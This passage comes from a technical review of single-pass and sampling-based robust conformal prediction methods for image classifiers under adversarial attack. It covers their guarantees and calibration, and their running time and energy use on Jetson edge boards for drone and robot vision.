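The sets in the third and last rows are trivial because the calibration set is too small, whatever the network. Zargarbashi and colleagues' remark that this size does not ultimately affect performance holds only above the minimum needed to exclude any label. BinCP avoids the problem because it calibrates for about 90% coverage at every radius. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, where BinCP with 2,000 copies returned 3.5 labels, RCP1 would need about 1,900 calibration images to exclude any label.

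The limit is clearer with the uniform noise that BinCP uses against ℓ1 attacks. With noise of width 2λ, an attack of size r can lower a probability by r/(2λ). A 90% target leaves only ten percentage points of room, so RCP1 cannot protect beyond r = 0.2λ (0.1 when λ = 0.5), however much calibration data it has. BinCP sets its required share at 0.6 and has far more room to lower it.

### Set sizes and running times

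Within these limits, RCP1 with one noisy copy does about as well as BinCP with 70 to 110 copies on CIFAR-10 and 64 to 128 on ImageNet. BinCP produces smaller sets when it uses a large sample. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, its sets have 2.8 labels with 2,000 copies, compared with 3.7 for RCP1. Zargarbashi and colleagues present RCP1 as an option for users who cannot run many passes. At the same setting, RCP1's sets were slightly larger with APS scores than with softmax scores, at 3.9 labels instead of 3.7.

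With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, prediction sets averaged 14 of the 1,000 labels at r = 0.06 and 34 at r = 0.25. At the smaller radius, 14% of the sets had at most one label. An average can hide a mix of very small sets and sets too large to be useful, so Zargarbashi and colleagues also counted the sets with five labels or fewer and checked that these contained the true label more than 90% of the time.

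A defender who runs one noisy copy instead of many can use the saved computation for a better model. For ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model to remove the noise and a 305-million-parameter vision transformer to classify the result, so the classifier needed no training on noisy images. On an NVIDIA H100, 1,000 images took 33 seconds with one noisy copy per image and 71 minutes with 128. One pass through this pipeline also took less time than BinCP's many passes through the much smaller ResNet, and produced smaller prediction sets.

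### The noise must be unpredictable

The earlier smoothing methods guarantee that if the set for the clean image would have contained the true label, the set for any attacked version contains it too, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 guarantees something weaker:

E[ min over x̃ in B_r(x) of Pr(y ∈ C(x̃)) ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over the noise on the test image, and the outer average is over images and calibration draws. The prediction set for a particular attacked image can exclude the true label on one draw of the noise and include it on the next.

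The attacker may know the network, the calibration images, the noise added to them and the threshold, since the proof holds all of these fixed, but must not know the noise that the defender will add to the test image. If the attacker can predict that noise, it becomes a constant shift, so they can run ordinary PGD on the shifted image and the theorem doesn't limit the damage. RSCP+ also depends on fresh noise, but an attacker who predicts its 256 draws still has to find one change that lowers the average over all 256 copies, whereas an attacker against RCP1 only has to spoil one copy.

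Fresh noise also gives an attacker who can resubmit the same image more chances to get a set that omits the true label. If the true label of an attacked image enters the set with probability 0.78, five submissions give a 71% chance of at least one set without it. The guarantee applies to each submission separately, so a system that acts on any single answer needs a limit on retries.

The randomness also affects honest users. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the sets that different noise draws produced for the same images, and RCP1's set sizes varied considerably more than those of BinCP with 150 copies. Coverage also depends more on the calibration draw. With 200 calibration images and r/σ = 1, about one calibration set in twenty would leave the guaranteed coverage under attack below 84%, while the corresponding figure for vanilla conformal prediction on clean data is about 86%.

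Real attacks reduce coverage less than these bounds allow. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a version of PGD designed for smoothed models, one-copy sets calibrated for 90% coverage without correction lost much less coverage than vanilla sets and stayed well above the theoretical lower bound.

### Controlling errors other than a missed label

Some tasks have errors that come in degrees. In image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to a class such as cars, the error might be the share of car pixels that it fails to mark. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the expected size of such an error below a chosen limit α. Let L(x, λ) be an error between 0 and 1 that never increases as the caution setting λ rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

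(1 + L(x₁, λ) + … + L(xₙ, λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the largest error the test input could have. Exchangeability then guarantees an expected error of at most α on clean inputs.

To make this robust, the defender measures each error on one noisy copy. An attack can raise an image's average error from v to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + r/σ). This bound is concave in v, so Jensen's inequality now works in the other direction and caps the average error under attack. The defender replaces α on the right-hand side with the stricter limit Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

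Zargarbashi and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with a 15% limit on missed pixels, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, which makes the stricter limit about 10%. In a single run with 100 calibration images, the share of car pixels missed fell from 14.0% to 8.3%, and the robust mask covered 11% of the image, about twice the area of the cars. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the image, but their mask covered 19% without protection and 25% with it. The radius is small, only enough to change one pixel value by about 15 of 255 brightness levels.

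### Approving a single label with a proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues later applied robust risk control to a different problem, deciding whether to trust a classifier's single predicted label. Ordinary smoothing approves the label only if no change to the input within the radius can alter the prediction. In their set-up, this takes 2,000 forward passes, 50 to choose the label by majority vote and 1,950 to certify it. Their method, ProxC, replaces the 1,950 certification passes with one. It adds noise to the input once and approves the label if the label's score on that noisy copy exceeds a threshold λ.

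This cheap test will sometimes approve a label that an attack has changed. ProxC limits how often that happens:

Pr[the attack changed the label and the proxy approved it] ≤ α,

for whatever attack within the radius the attacker picks. The probability is over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise. As with RCP1, the attacker may know everything except the fresh noise. The defender does not have to keep one seed secret forever, as long as each query gets new noise.

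The defender calibrates λ on clean inputs, which need no labels, in three steps.

1. Run the full 2,000-pass certificate on each calibration input. If it succeeds, no attack within the radius can change that label, so the proxy cannot make a false approval there.
2. Run the proxy on one noisy copy of each remaining input, and count how many it approves at a given λ.
3. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + count)/(n + 1) is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

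With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit in step 3 is 2.7%. Of 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may therefore approve at most 12 that the full certificate rejected. The defender never sees the clean version of an attacked test input, but the argument still works because the attacker cannot change whether that clean input is certifiable. The attacker can influence only the proxy's approval, and smoothing bounds that influence.

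Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a fallback version that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a label. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%.

| Radius r | Labels certified, smoothing (2,000 passes) | Labels approved, ProxC (51 passes) | Approved but not certifiable | Average passes, ProxC with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 523 |
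| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | – | – |

At r = 0.14, the fallback version approved 72.4% of labels, slightly more than smoothing, because that figure includes the proxy's mistaken approvals. The average of 829 passes is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of inputs. Its approval rate implies that it rejects 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907.

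The fourth column overstates the danger. It counts every approved label that smoothing could not certify, including those that no attack could have changed. It is 4.2% even at a radius of zero, where there is no attack. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.12, they measured a false-approval rate of 0.7%.

ProxC fails at r = 0.75 for the same reason as RCP1. The limit in step 3 falls below 0.1%, and meeting it would take about 1,200 calibration inputs, but the experiments used 200 to 500. A variant, ProxC-H, avoids this by running the proxy on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input and bounding each approval probability separately. With the diffusion model and transformer on ImageNet, it raised approvals at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8%, and approved 38.9% at r = 0.75. It chooses λ with one set of noise draws and checks it with another, because searching many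 thresholds on the same draws would favour one that looked safe by chance. ProxC-H still takes 51 passes when in use.

ProxC-A instead drops the full certificate. It runs the model once, on a noisy copy of the input, and uses that pass both to predict the label and to decide whether to approve it. Its guarantee limits how often the noisy label both differs from the model's prediction on the clean input and is approved.

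The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of labels, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. False approvals are also more common in some classes. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, smoothing could not certify 6% of the labels that the proxy approved, but for cats and deer the figure was 12%. Approval concerns a label's stability, so an approved label can still be wrong. At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy approved labels for 56.1% of images, with correct labels for 48.5% and wrong ones for almost 8%. A prediction set, by contrast, has a stated probability of containing the true label.

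The best deterministic certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues cite comes from a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters, which certified correct labels on 41.2% of ImageNet images at the same radius. Its guarantee is much stronger than ProxC's because it holds for each certified image individually.

### A network that predicts the vote

Both RCP1 and ProxC need fewer passes but give a weaker guarantee. Other researchers have tried to obtain the result of the sampling with less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), one such attempt, states that a tight certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from a single clean image.

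A noise-trained classifier first labels 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, and the share of votes for each class is recorded. A surrogate model starts as a copy of the classifier, and training adjusts only its last layer until its outputs match these shares. In use, one forward pass through the surrogate gives a label and its predicted vote share.

The prediction may be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a margin δ, which they calibrate once. On held-out images they compare the predicted share with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from real sampling, and take a high quantile of the differences as δ. If the predicted share minus δ exceeds one half, the system certifies the label up to the radius

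σΦ⁻¹(predicted share − δ).

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.02, a predicted share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.29.

Park and colleagues report that this matches smoothing with 10,000 copies to within 0.84 percentage points of certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct and certified label. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 70.3% and 70.9%. But the comparison allows a failure probability of 25%, so the predicted share minus δ may exceed the true share for one image in four. A lower failure probability requires a larger δ. No predicted share can exceed 1, so δ also sets the largest radius the method can certify, given here in brackets.

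| Failure probability | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.00 (no limit) | 0.07 (0.37) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (0.51) | 0.14 (0.27) | 0.22 (0.19) | 0.40 (0.06) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.02) | 0.57 (none) | 0.76 (none) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.33 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.01) | 0.66 (none) |

At a 1% failure level, the method cannot certify any image on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so by the paper's own definition its certified accuracy should be zero. The appendix instead reports 33.9% and 27.4% on these datasets at every failure level. These figures evidently ignore δ, so the 0.84-point gap shows that the surrogate predicts labels about as well as smoothing does, but not that its certificates are as good. The same problem affects the claim that RRISE certifies up to 1.9 times as many images as an earlier surrogate, because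 on CIFAR-100 that surrogate had a δ of 0.98 and could not have certified anything.

The method also needs many queries before it saves any computation. Labelling 50,000 training images with 10,000 copies each takes 500 million passes, which the method makes up for after about 50,000 queries on the CIFAR datasets and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Compared with methods that stop sampling early on easy images, it saves computation only after about 165,000 to 425,000 queries, depending on the dataset.

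More seriously, the calibration of δ assumes that test images are exchangeable with the calibration images, and an attacked image is not. The surrogate is an ordinary, unsmoothed network, so a small change to the image may sharply raise the share it predicts for a wrong label. The certificate for a clean image guarantees that the smoothed classifier would give the same label to every altered version within the radius, but the system returns the surrogate's label, which is not guaranteed to match the smoothed classifier's on an altered image. ProxC handles this case by adding noise to the received input and tightening its limit from α to Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). The RRISE guarantee has no corresponding step.

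## What an onboard computer can afford

Drones and ground robots often have to classify images with a small, battery-powered computer. Robust prediction sets require extra forward passes, which take time and energy, and they leave users with more labels to choose from.

### Passes between two frames

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33.3 ms between frames. If the computer processes the N noisy copies of an image in batches, the time per image is roughly N divided by the number of copies the network can process per second.

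NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin is a common choice for this kind of work. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) lists the developer kit at 11 × 11 × 7 cm, with a maximum power of 72 W. *Accelerating Deep Learning Inference* (Ratul, Zhou and Yang, 2025) reports speeds for ImageNet classifiers on this board with 16-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA's TensorRT software. The large ResNet-152 reached 652 images per second, and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, reached 1,382. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* gives 6,424 images per second for ResNet-50 in version 3.1 of MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

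| Passes per image | ResNet-152 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.64 ms |
| 150 | 230 ms | 109 ms | 23 ms |
| 256 | 393 ms | 185 ms | 40 ms |
| 2,000 | 3.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.31 s |
| 10,000 | 15 s | 7.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Most passes in 33.3 ms | 21 | 46 | 214 |

The single-pass times for ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2 are averages over batches of 2 to 128 images, so a single image would probably take longer. Even so, one pass fits easily between frames. BinCP's 150 passes fit only at NVIDIA's speed, and 2,000 passes do not fit at all.

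NVIDIA's figure is close to a best case. Prashanthi and colleagues counted about 9 billion arithmetic operations per image for ResNet-50, and they could get at most 14.7 trillion operations per second from the board using ordinary 32-bit numbers. That allows at most about 1,600 images per second, so NVIDIA must have used lower-precision arithmetic. At 1,600 images per second, 150 passes take 94 ms.

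The software affects speed as much as the network does. With ResNet-152, Ratul and colleagues reached 932 images per second in PyTorch but only 7.5 in ONNX Runtime. At the slower rate, 150 passes would take 20 seconds. PyTorch also beat TensorRT's best throughput on this network, although PyTorch's average time per image was four times as long. Their description of the board also names two incompatible GPU designs. A defender should therefore time the exact network, software and batch size they will use.

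Smaller boards leave less time for repeated passes. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) reports 3.1 ms per image for EfficientNet-B0, another small network, on a Jetson Orin Nano in a 15 W mode. Ten sequential passes would take about 31 ms, which would fill the time between frames even without counting image decoding and resizing.

The newer Jetson Thor is faster than Orin, but probably not by enough. In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), a robot-control model ran about 2.5 times as fast on Thor as on Orin. With the same speedup, 150 passes of ResNet-152 would still take 92 ms. In *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*, Daws (2026) reports a 6.4-fold cut in running time, but this was for AI agents that work through many steps, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

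### Batches and deadlines

Smoothing suits batch processing because all N copies of an image are available at once. By NVIDIA's figures, ResNet-50 takes 0.64 ms to process an image alone and 0.16 ms per image in a batch, so batching cuts the time for 150 passes from 96 ms to 23 ms.

The gain from batching shrinks as images get larger, because a single large image can keep the GPU busy. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), batching 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images on an AGX Orin raised throughput by only 13%, and batches of more than about three images gave no further gain.

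A typical vision system also has more than one thing to classify per frame. If a detector finds two vehicles and the classifier runs 150 copies of each, NVIDIA's 23 ms becomes 47 ms and the system falls behind the camera. When images arrive at random times, for example from a motion sensor, delays build up even below full load. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a standard approximation for the average response time,

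R = T / (1 − ρ),

where T is the processing time per image and ρ is the share of time the processor is busy. With T = 23 ms and ρ = 0.7, the average response takes about 77 ms. Frames from a single camera arrive at regular intervals, so they avoid most of this delay.

Published latencies can also leave out slow cases. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf's single-image latency is the time within which 90% of images finish. At 30 frames a second, about three frames every second may take longer.

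### Energy per frame

The energy of one pass is power divided by throughput. In NVIDIA's low-power mode, the AGX Orin draws 23.6 W and runs ResNet-50 at 3,526 images per second, so each pass uses 0.0067 joules. Ratul and colleagues report 28.3 W and 652 images per second for ResNet-152 with TensorRT, or 0.043 joules per pass.

| Passes per image | ResNet-50, energy per image | ResNet-50, power at 30 frames/s | ResNet-152, energy per image | ResNet-152, power at 30 frames/s |
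|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 J | 0.2 W | 0.04 J | 1.3 W |
| 150 | 1.0 J | 30 W | 6.5 J | 195 W |
| 256 | 1.7 J | 51 W | 11 J | 334 W |
| 2,000 | 13 J | 400 W | 87 J | 2,600 W |
| 10,000 | 67 J | 2,000 W | 434 J | 13,000 W |

Every row with 150 or more passes requires more than one board. A drone would need 17 boards in low-power mode to run 2,000 passes of ResNet-50 per frame.

The first row understates energy use because the board uses power even when idle. Prashanthi and colleagues measured 17.9 W of idle power in the fastest mode, or 0.6 joules per frame at 30 frames a second. A single pass adds almost nothing to that, and neither does switching from vanilla conformal prediction to a robust method that needs one pass.

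The two sets of power figures are not directly comparable. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* explains that the benchmark measures whole-system power at the wall socket, whereas Ratul and colleagues used sensors on the board and averaged over all batch sizes.

Slowing the processor reduces power but can increase the energy per image. In one test by Prashanthi and colleagues, a batch of text inputs took 1.9 seconds at 62 W in the fastest mode and 16.7 seconds at 16 W in a slow one. The slow run used 260 joules and the fast one 119. The most efficient mode used at most 15% less energy than the fastest, which makes little difference to a method that needs 2,000 passes.

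An onboard computer can run many passes per image if it certifies only a few images. At one image per second, running ResNet-50 on 2,000 noisy copies of each image takes 0.57 seconds and 13 joules in low-power mode. The calibration images must then be selected by the same rule as the images to be certified. If the system certifies only images on which the classifier is unsure, a threshold calibrated on ordinary images may give too little coverage.

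### The one-time cost of calibration

Calibration happens before deployment, so it does not have to run at a camera's frame rate. The next table assumes the ResNet-152 speed of 652 passes per second and counts only forward passes.

| Method | Calibration images | Passes per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP1 | 200 | 1 | 0.3 seconds |
| BinCP | 200 | 150 | 46 seconds |
| CAS | 200 | 10,000 | 51 minutes |
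| ProxC | 500 | about 2,000 | 26 minutes |
| ProxC-H | 500 | about 22,000 | 4.7 hours |

Even the slowest of these could run overnight on the board. Labelling is likely to be a bigger burden than computing time, because someone has to identify the object in each calibration image. ProxC, which approves single labels instead of building sets, needs no labelled calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating it on a few recent images when conditions change. A prediction-set method would need new labels each time, which may be hard to get in the field.

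### When a set is small enough to use

Average set size can be a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose one method returns a single label for half of all images and all 1,000 labels for the rest, while another returns 100 labels for every image. Only the first method ever gives a definite answer, even though its average set is about five times as large (about 500 labels versus 100).

Counting single-label sets is better, but it can hide errors. The 1,000-label sets in this example always contain the true label, so if overall coverage is 90%, the single-label sets can be right only 80% of the time. A user who acts only on single-label sets would then see a 20% error rate, twice the overall rate of 10%.

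A report on a method should separately give the share of prediction sets below a useful size and the coverage of those sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues did this for RCP1 with a limit of five labels. The share of trivial sets is also worth reporting, and so is the share of empty sets, because a count of sets with "at most one label" combines empty sets with useful single-label sets.

Whether a prediction set is small enough to be useful depends on what the user will do with it. A robot that only has to avoid trees can use a set of six tree species, but the set {ambulance, armoured vehicle} may leave the most important question unanswered. For such tasks, the number of different actions the labels require is more informative than the number of labels.

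Consecutive video frames usually show the same object, so errors tend to come in runs, and 90% coverage does not mean that the true label appears in 27 of every 30 frames. RCP1 also draws new noise for each frame, as it does for a resubmitted image, so a system that rules out a label after a single omission could easily rule out the true one within a second.

One remedy is to keep every label that appears in more than half of the frames' prediction sets. If each set misses the true label with probability at most 10%, the expected share of sets that miss it is also at most 10%. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half of them miss it is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The combined set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 80%, however strongly the frames depend on each other. To guarantee 90%, each frame's set needs 95% coverage.

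### People working with prediction sets

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues as evidence that prediction sets help people make faster and more accurate decisions. That is encouraging for conformal prediction in general, but it does not settle whether robust sets help.

Robust sets are larger, so they take longer to read. On ImageNet at r = 0.25, RCP1 returned 34 labels on average, too many for anyone to use quickly. Robust sets could still help when an attack has removed the true label from an ordinary set, because a short list without the right answer may mislead people more than a long list that includes it. A study to test this would have to show participants both attacked and clean images, and compare robust sets with ordinary sets and with the classifier's single best guess. It should also limit the time per image, because a list that helps an analyst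 at a desk may slow down someone who has two seconds to respond.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the number of passes needed during use, excluding calibration. "Queries" means the defender needs only the network's outputs, although smoothing usually gives small prediction sets only if the network was trained with noise.

| Method | Passes per image | Access | Guarantee | Effect of a failed assumption |
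|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1 | Queries | Coverage on clean images | A small attack can remove most true labels |
| aPRCP | 1 | Queries | Coverage under random changes | A deliberately chosen change can remove the true label |
| RSCP | 64–256 | Queries | Robust coverage with infinitely many copies | Sampling error can lower coverage below the target |
| RSCP+ | 128–4,096 | Queries | Robust coverage | Predictable noise invalidates the guarantee |
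| CAS | 2,000–10,000 | Queries | Robust coverage | Same as RSCP+ |
| BinCP | 150–2,000 | Queries | Robust coverage | Same as RSCP+ |
| RCP1 | 1 | Queries | Robust coverage on average over the noise | An attacker who predicts the noise has only one copy to spoil |
| ProxC | 51 | Queries | Limit on approving a label that an attack changed | Predictable noise invalidates the limit |
| VRCP-C | 1 | Weights | Robust coverage, no sampling | The bounds may not hold for a network altered after verification |
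| lip-rcp | 1 | Specially trained network | Robust coverage, no sampling | Rounding can break the limit on how fast scores change |

All the robust methods lose their guarantee if an attack exceeds the radius. They can also lose coverage without an attack if the calibration images do not resemble the images in use.

The published set sizes cannot be used to rank these methods because the test conditions differed. On ImageNet, the average set contained 111 labels for lip-rcp, 34 for RCP1 and about 10 for RSCP+ with 1,024 copies. But lip-rcp was tested at a radius of 0.02, and the other two at 0.25. RSCP+ also needed over a thousand passes, while lip-rcp and RCP1 needed one. The networks and the amounts of calibration data differed too.

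A fair comparison for an onboard system would fix the time per image instead of the number of passes. By NVIDIA's figures, ResNet-50 can process 214 copies of an image in 33 ms. A one-pass method could use the same time to run a larger network, but not the diffusion model and transformer from the RCP1 experiments, which take about 33 ms per image even on an H100. Among the methods in the table that fit every board above, only RCP1 gives worst-case protection with an ordinary architecture and no verifier.

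### Compressing the network

Networks on small boards usually run with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. This compression changes the scores, so a threshold calibrated on the original network may be wrong for the compressed one. If 10% of true-label scores fall below the threshold before compression and 15% do afterward, coverage drops from 90% to 85% even without an attack.

Compressing a network can greatly change its accuracy. In *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026), the 8-bit version of one classifier on a Jetson Orin NX had an accuracy of 75%, 94% or 95%, depending on how the developers converted it. Calibrating on the compressed network restores coverage in all three cases, but the 75% version would probably need much larger prediction sets.

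Converting the network to 8-bit numbers often uses sample images to choose the range of values those numbers cover. These images should be separate from the conformal calibration set, because the compressed network has been fitted to them. For a smoothed classifier, they should also contain noise. Noise with σ = 0.5 pushes about a third of mid-grey pixels outside the normal range from black to white, and a range chosen from clean images could cut these values off.

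Compression affects the proofs behind smoothing less than those behind verifiers and Lipschitz networks. The smoothing bound holds for any function of the noisy input, including one that rounds its numbers, provided the system adds the noise before rounding. Rounding makes a Lipschitz network's output jump in small steps, and an arbitrarily small change to the input can trigger a jump, so the defender would have to add the largest possible rounding error to the margin. A verifier has to analyse the network with its rounding or allow for the difference that rounding makes.

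Noise training and smoothing appear to reduce accuracy substantially, even when nobody attacks. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ProxC experiments, a ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.5 gave a correct label that smoothing could certify at radius zero on 60% of ImageNet images. Ratul and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy for an ordinary MobileNetV2, which has about an eighth as many parameters. The two test procedures differ, but the much smaller network was more accurate by about ten percentage points. None of the Jetson measurements used noise-trained networks, so it is unclear how well such networks tolerate compression.

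### Extra samples for difficult images

Many images are easy to classify, so a defender might run the model on a few noisy copies first and add more only if the prediction set is too large. This saves time on average, but it also gives the true label more chances to be left out of the set.

Suppose a system builds an RCP1 set, builds a second one with fresh noise if the first is large, and returns the smaller of the two. If each set misses the true label with probability at most 10%, the returned set can miss it with probability up to 20%. The simplest correction is to split the allowed error evenly between the two attempts, giving each 95% robust coverage. With r/σ = 0.5, this raises the calibration target for each attempt from 96.3% to 98.4% and the minimum number of calibration images from 26 to 62.

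The correction has less effect on methods that estimate an average or a vote share, because their sampling margins grow slowly as the allowed error shrinks. In the BinCP example with 150 copies, allowing for two looks at the data instead of one raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.196 to 0.202, and allowing for ten raises it to 0.215. The defender must fix the maximum number of looks in advance, because a system that keeps sampling until it gets a small prediction set has no fixed error rate.

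Adaptive sampling also lets an attacker slow the system down. At NVIDIA's ResNet-50 speed, ProxC's 51 passes take 8 ms without the fallback. With the fallback, ProxC averages 829 passes per image at r = 0.14, or 0.13 seconds, but an image that the proxy rejects takes 0.31 seconds. An attacker can force that longer time on every image by making each one look doubtful to the proxy. The hardware therefore has to meet its deadline with the maximum number of passes, or the system needs a safe response when time runs out, such as returning all labels.

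### A testable requirement for military systems

Military vision systems on small drones and vehicles face tight limits on size, weight and power, and opponents have a strong motive to fool them. A requirement that a classifier be "robust to adversarial attack" can't be tested because it doesn't specify the attack or the acceptable error. The next table shows a more precise requirement, with invented values.

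| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean images | Specified camera, vehicle types, distances and weather |
| Norm and radius | Euclidean distance of 0.25 on the resized 224 × 224 image, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Coverage | At least 90% under any change within the radius |
| Largest useful set | At most 3 labels for at least 80% of images, with 90% coverage among those sets |
| Passes and deadline | At most 150 passes, result within 33 ms for every frame |
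| Power | At most 25 W for the whole computer at the highest operating temperature |
| Noise source | Fresh random noise for each image, drawn after capture and unpredictable to an attacker |
| Response to large sets | Pass the image to an operator and take no automatic action |

It matters whether the radius is measured before or after resizing, because resizing changes distances. If the software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, a change of length 1 in the camera image shrinks to at most 0.25. If it instead keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker can put the whole change into those pixels, and its length stays 1.

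Testers can check some of these items directly, including coverage on clean images. If the prediction set contains the true label for 920 of 1,000 independent test images, they can claim coverage of at least 90% with about 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a delivered system has only one. With 1,000 calibration images, a developer using vanilla conformal prediction therefore needs a target of about 91.5% to have a 95% chance that the system reaches 90%. If some classes matter more than others, the developer can calibrate each class separately, but RCP1 with r/σ = 0.5 then needs at least 26 calibration images of every class.

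Robust coverage is harder to test, since no list of attacks includes every possible change. If an attack within the radius lowers coverage below 90%, something is wrong, but withstanding every attack tried is much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds. Testers should also check that the noise has the stated distribution, that the attacker cannot predict it, and that the calibration used the final compressed network, because the proof assumes all three. Developers who need to repeat a test can record each random seed after use instead of fixing one in advance.

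Keeping prediction sets small enough to be useful may be the hardest requirement to meet. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, BinCP's sets averaged 3.8 labels with 150 noisy copies of each image and 2.8 with 2,000, at radius r = 0.25 and noise level σ = 0.5. To get useful sets, a developer would need a better network, an easier set of classes or a smaller radius.

A system that meets every item is still protected against only some of the threats it is likely to face. A Euclidean radius of 0.25 suits tampering with the digital image, but an opponent in the field is more likely to repaint a vehicle or attach a patch, which changes the image by far more than that radius. Opponents can also choose where and how to appear, so the clean images may no longer resemble the calibration set. The requirement therefore needs separate tests for physical attacks and unfamiliar conditions.

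The time and energy figures above for robust methods are estimates, because the Jetson measurements come from ordinary classifiers. The robust-set experiments that name their graphics cards used desktop and data-centre models such as the GTX 1080 Ti, A40 and H100. A hardware trial would have to include the time to generate the noise, which takes about 23 million random numbers per frame for 150 copies of a 224 × 224 colour image. It should also run long enough for the board to heat up. Prashanthi and colleagues kept the fan at full speed to stop the processor from slowing down, but a sealed drone may have no fan.
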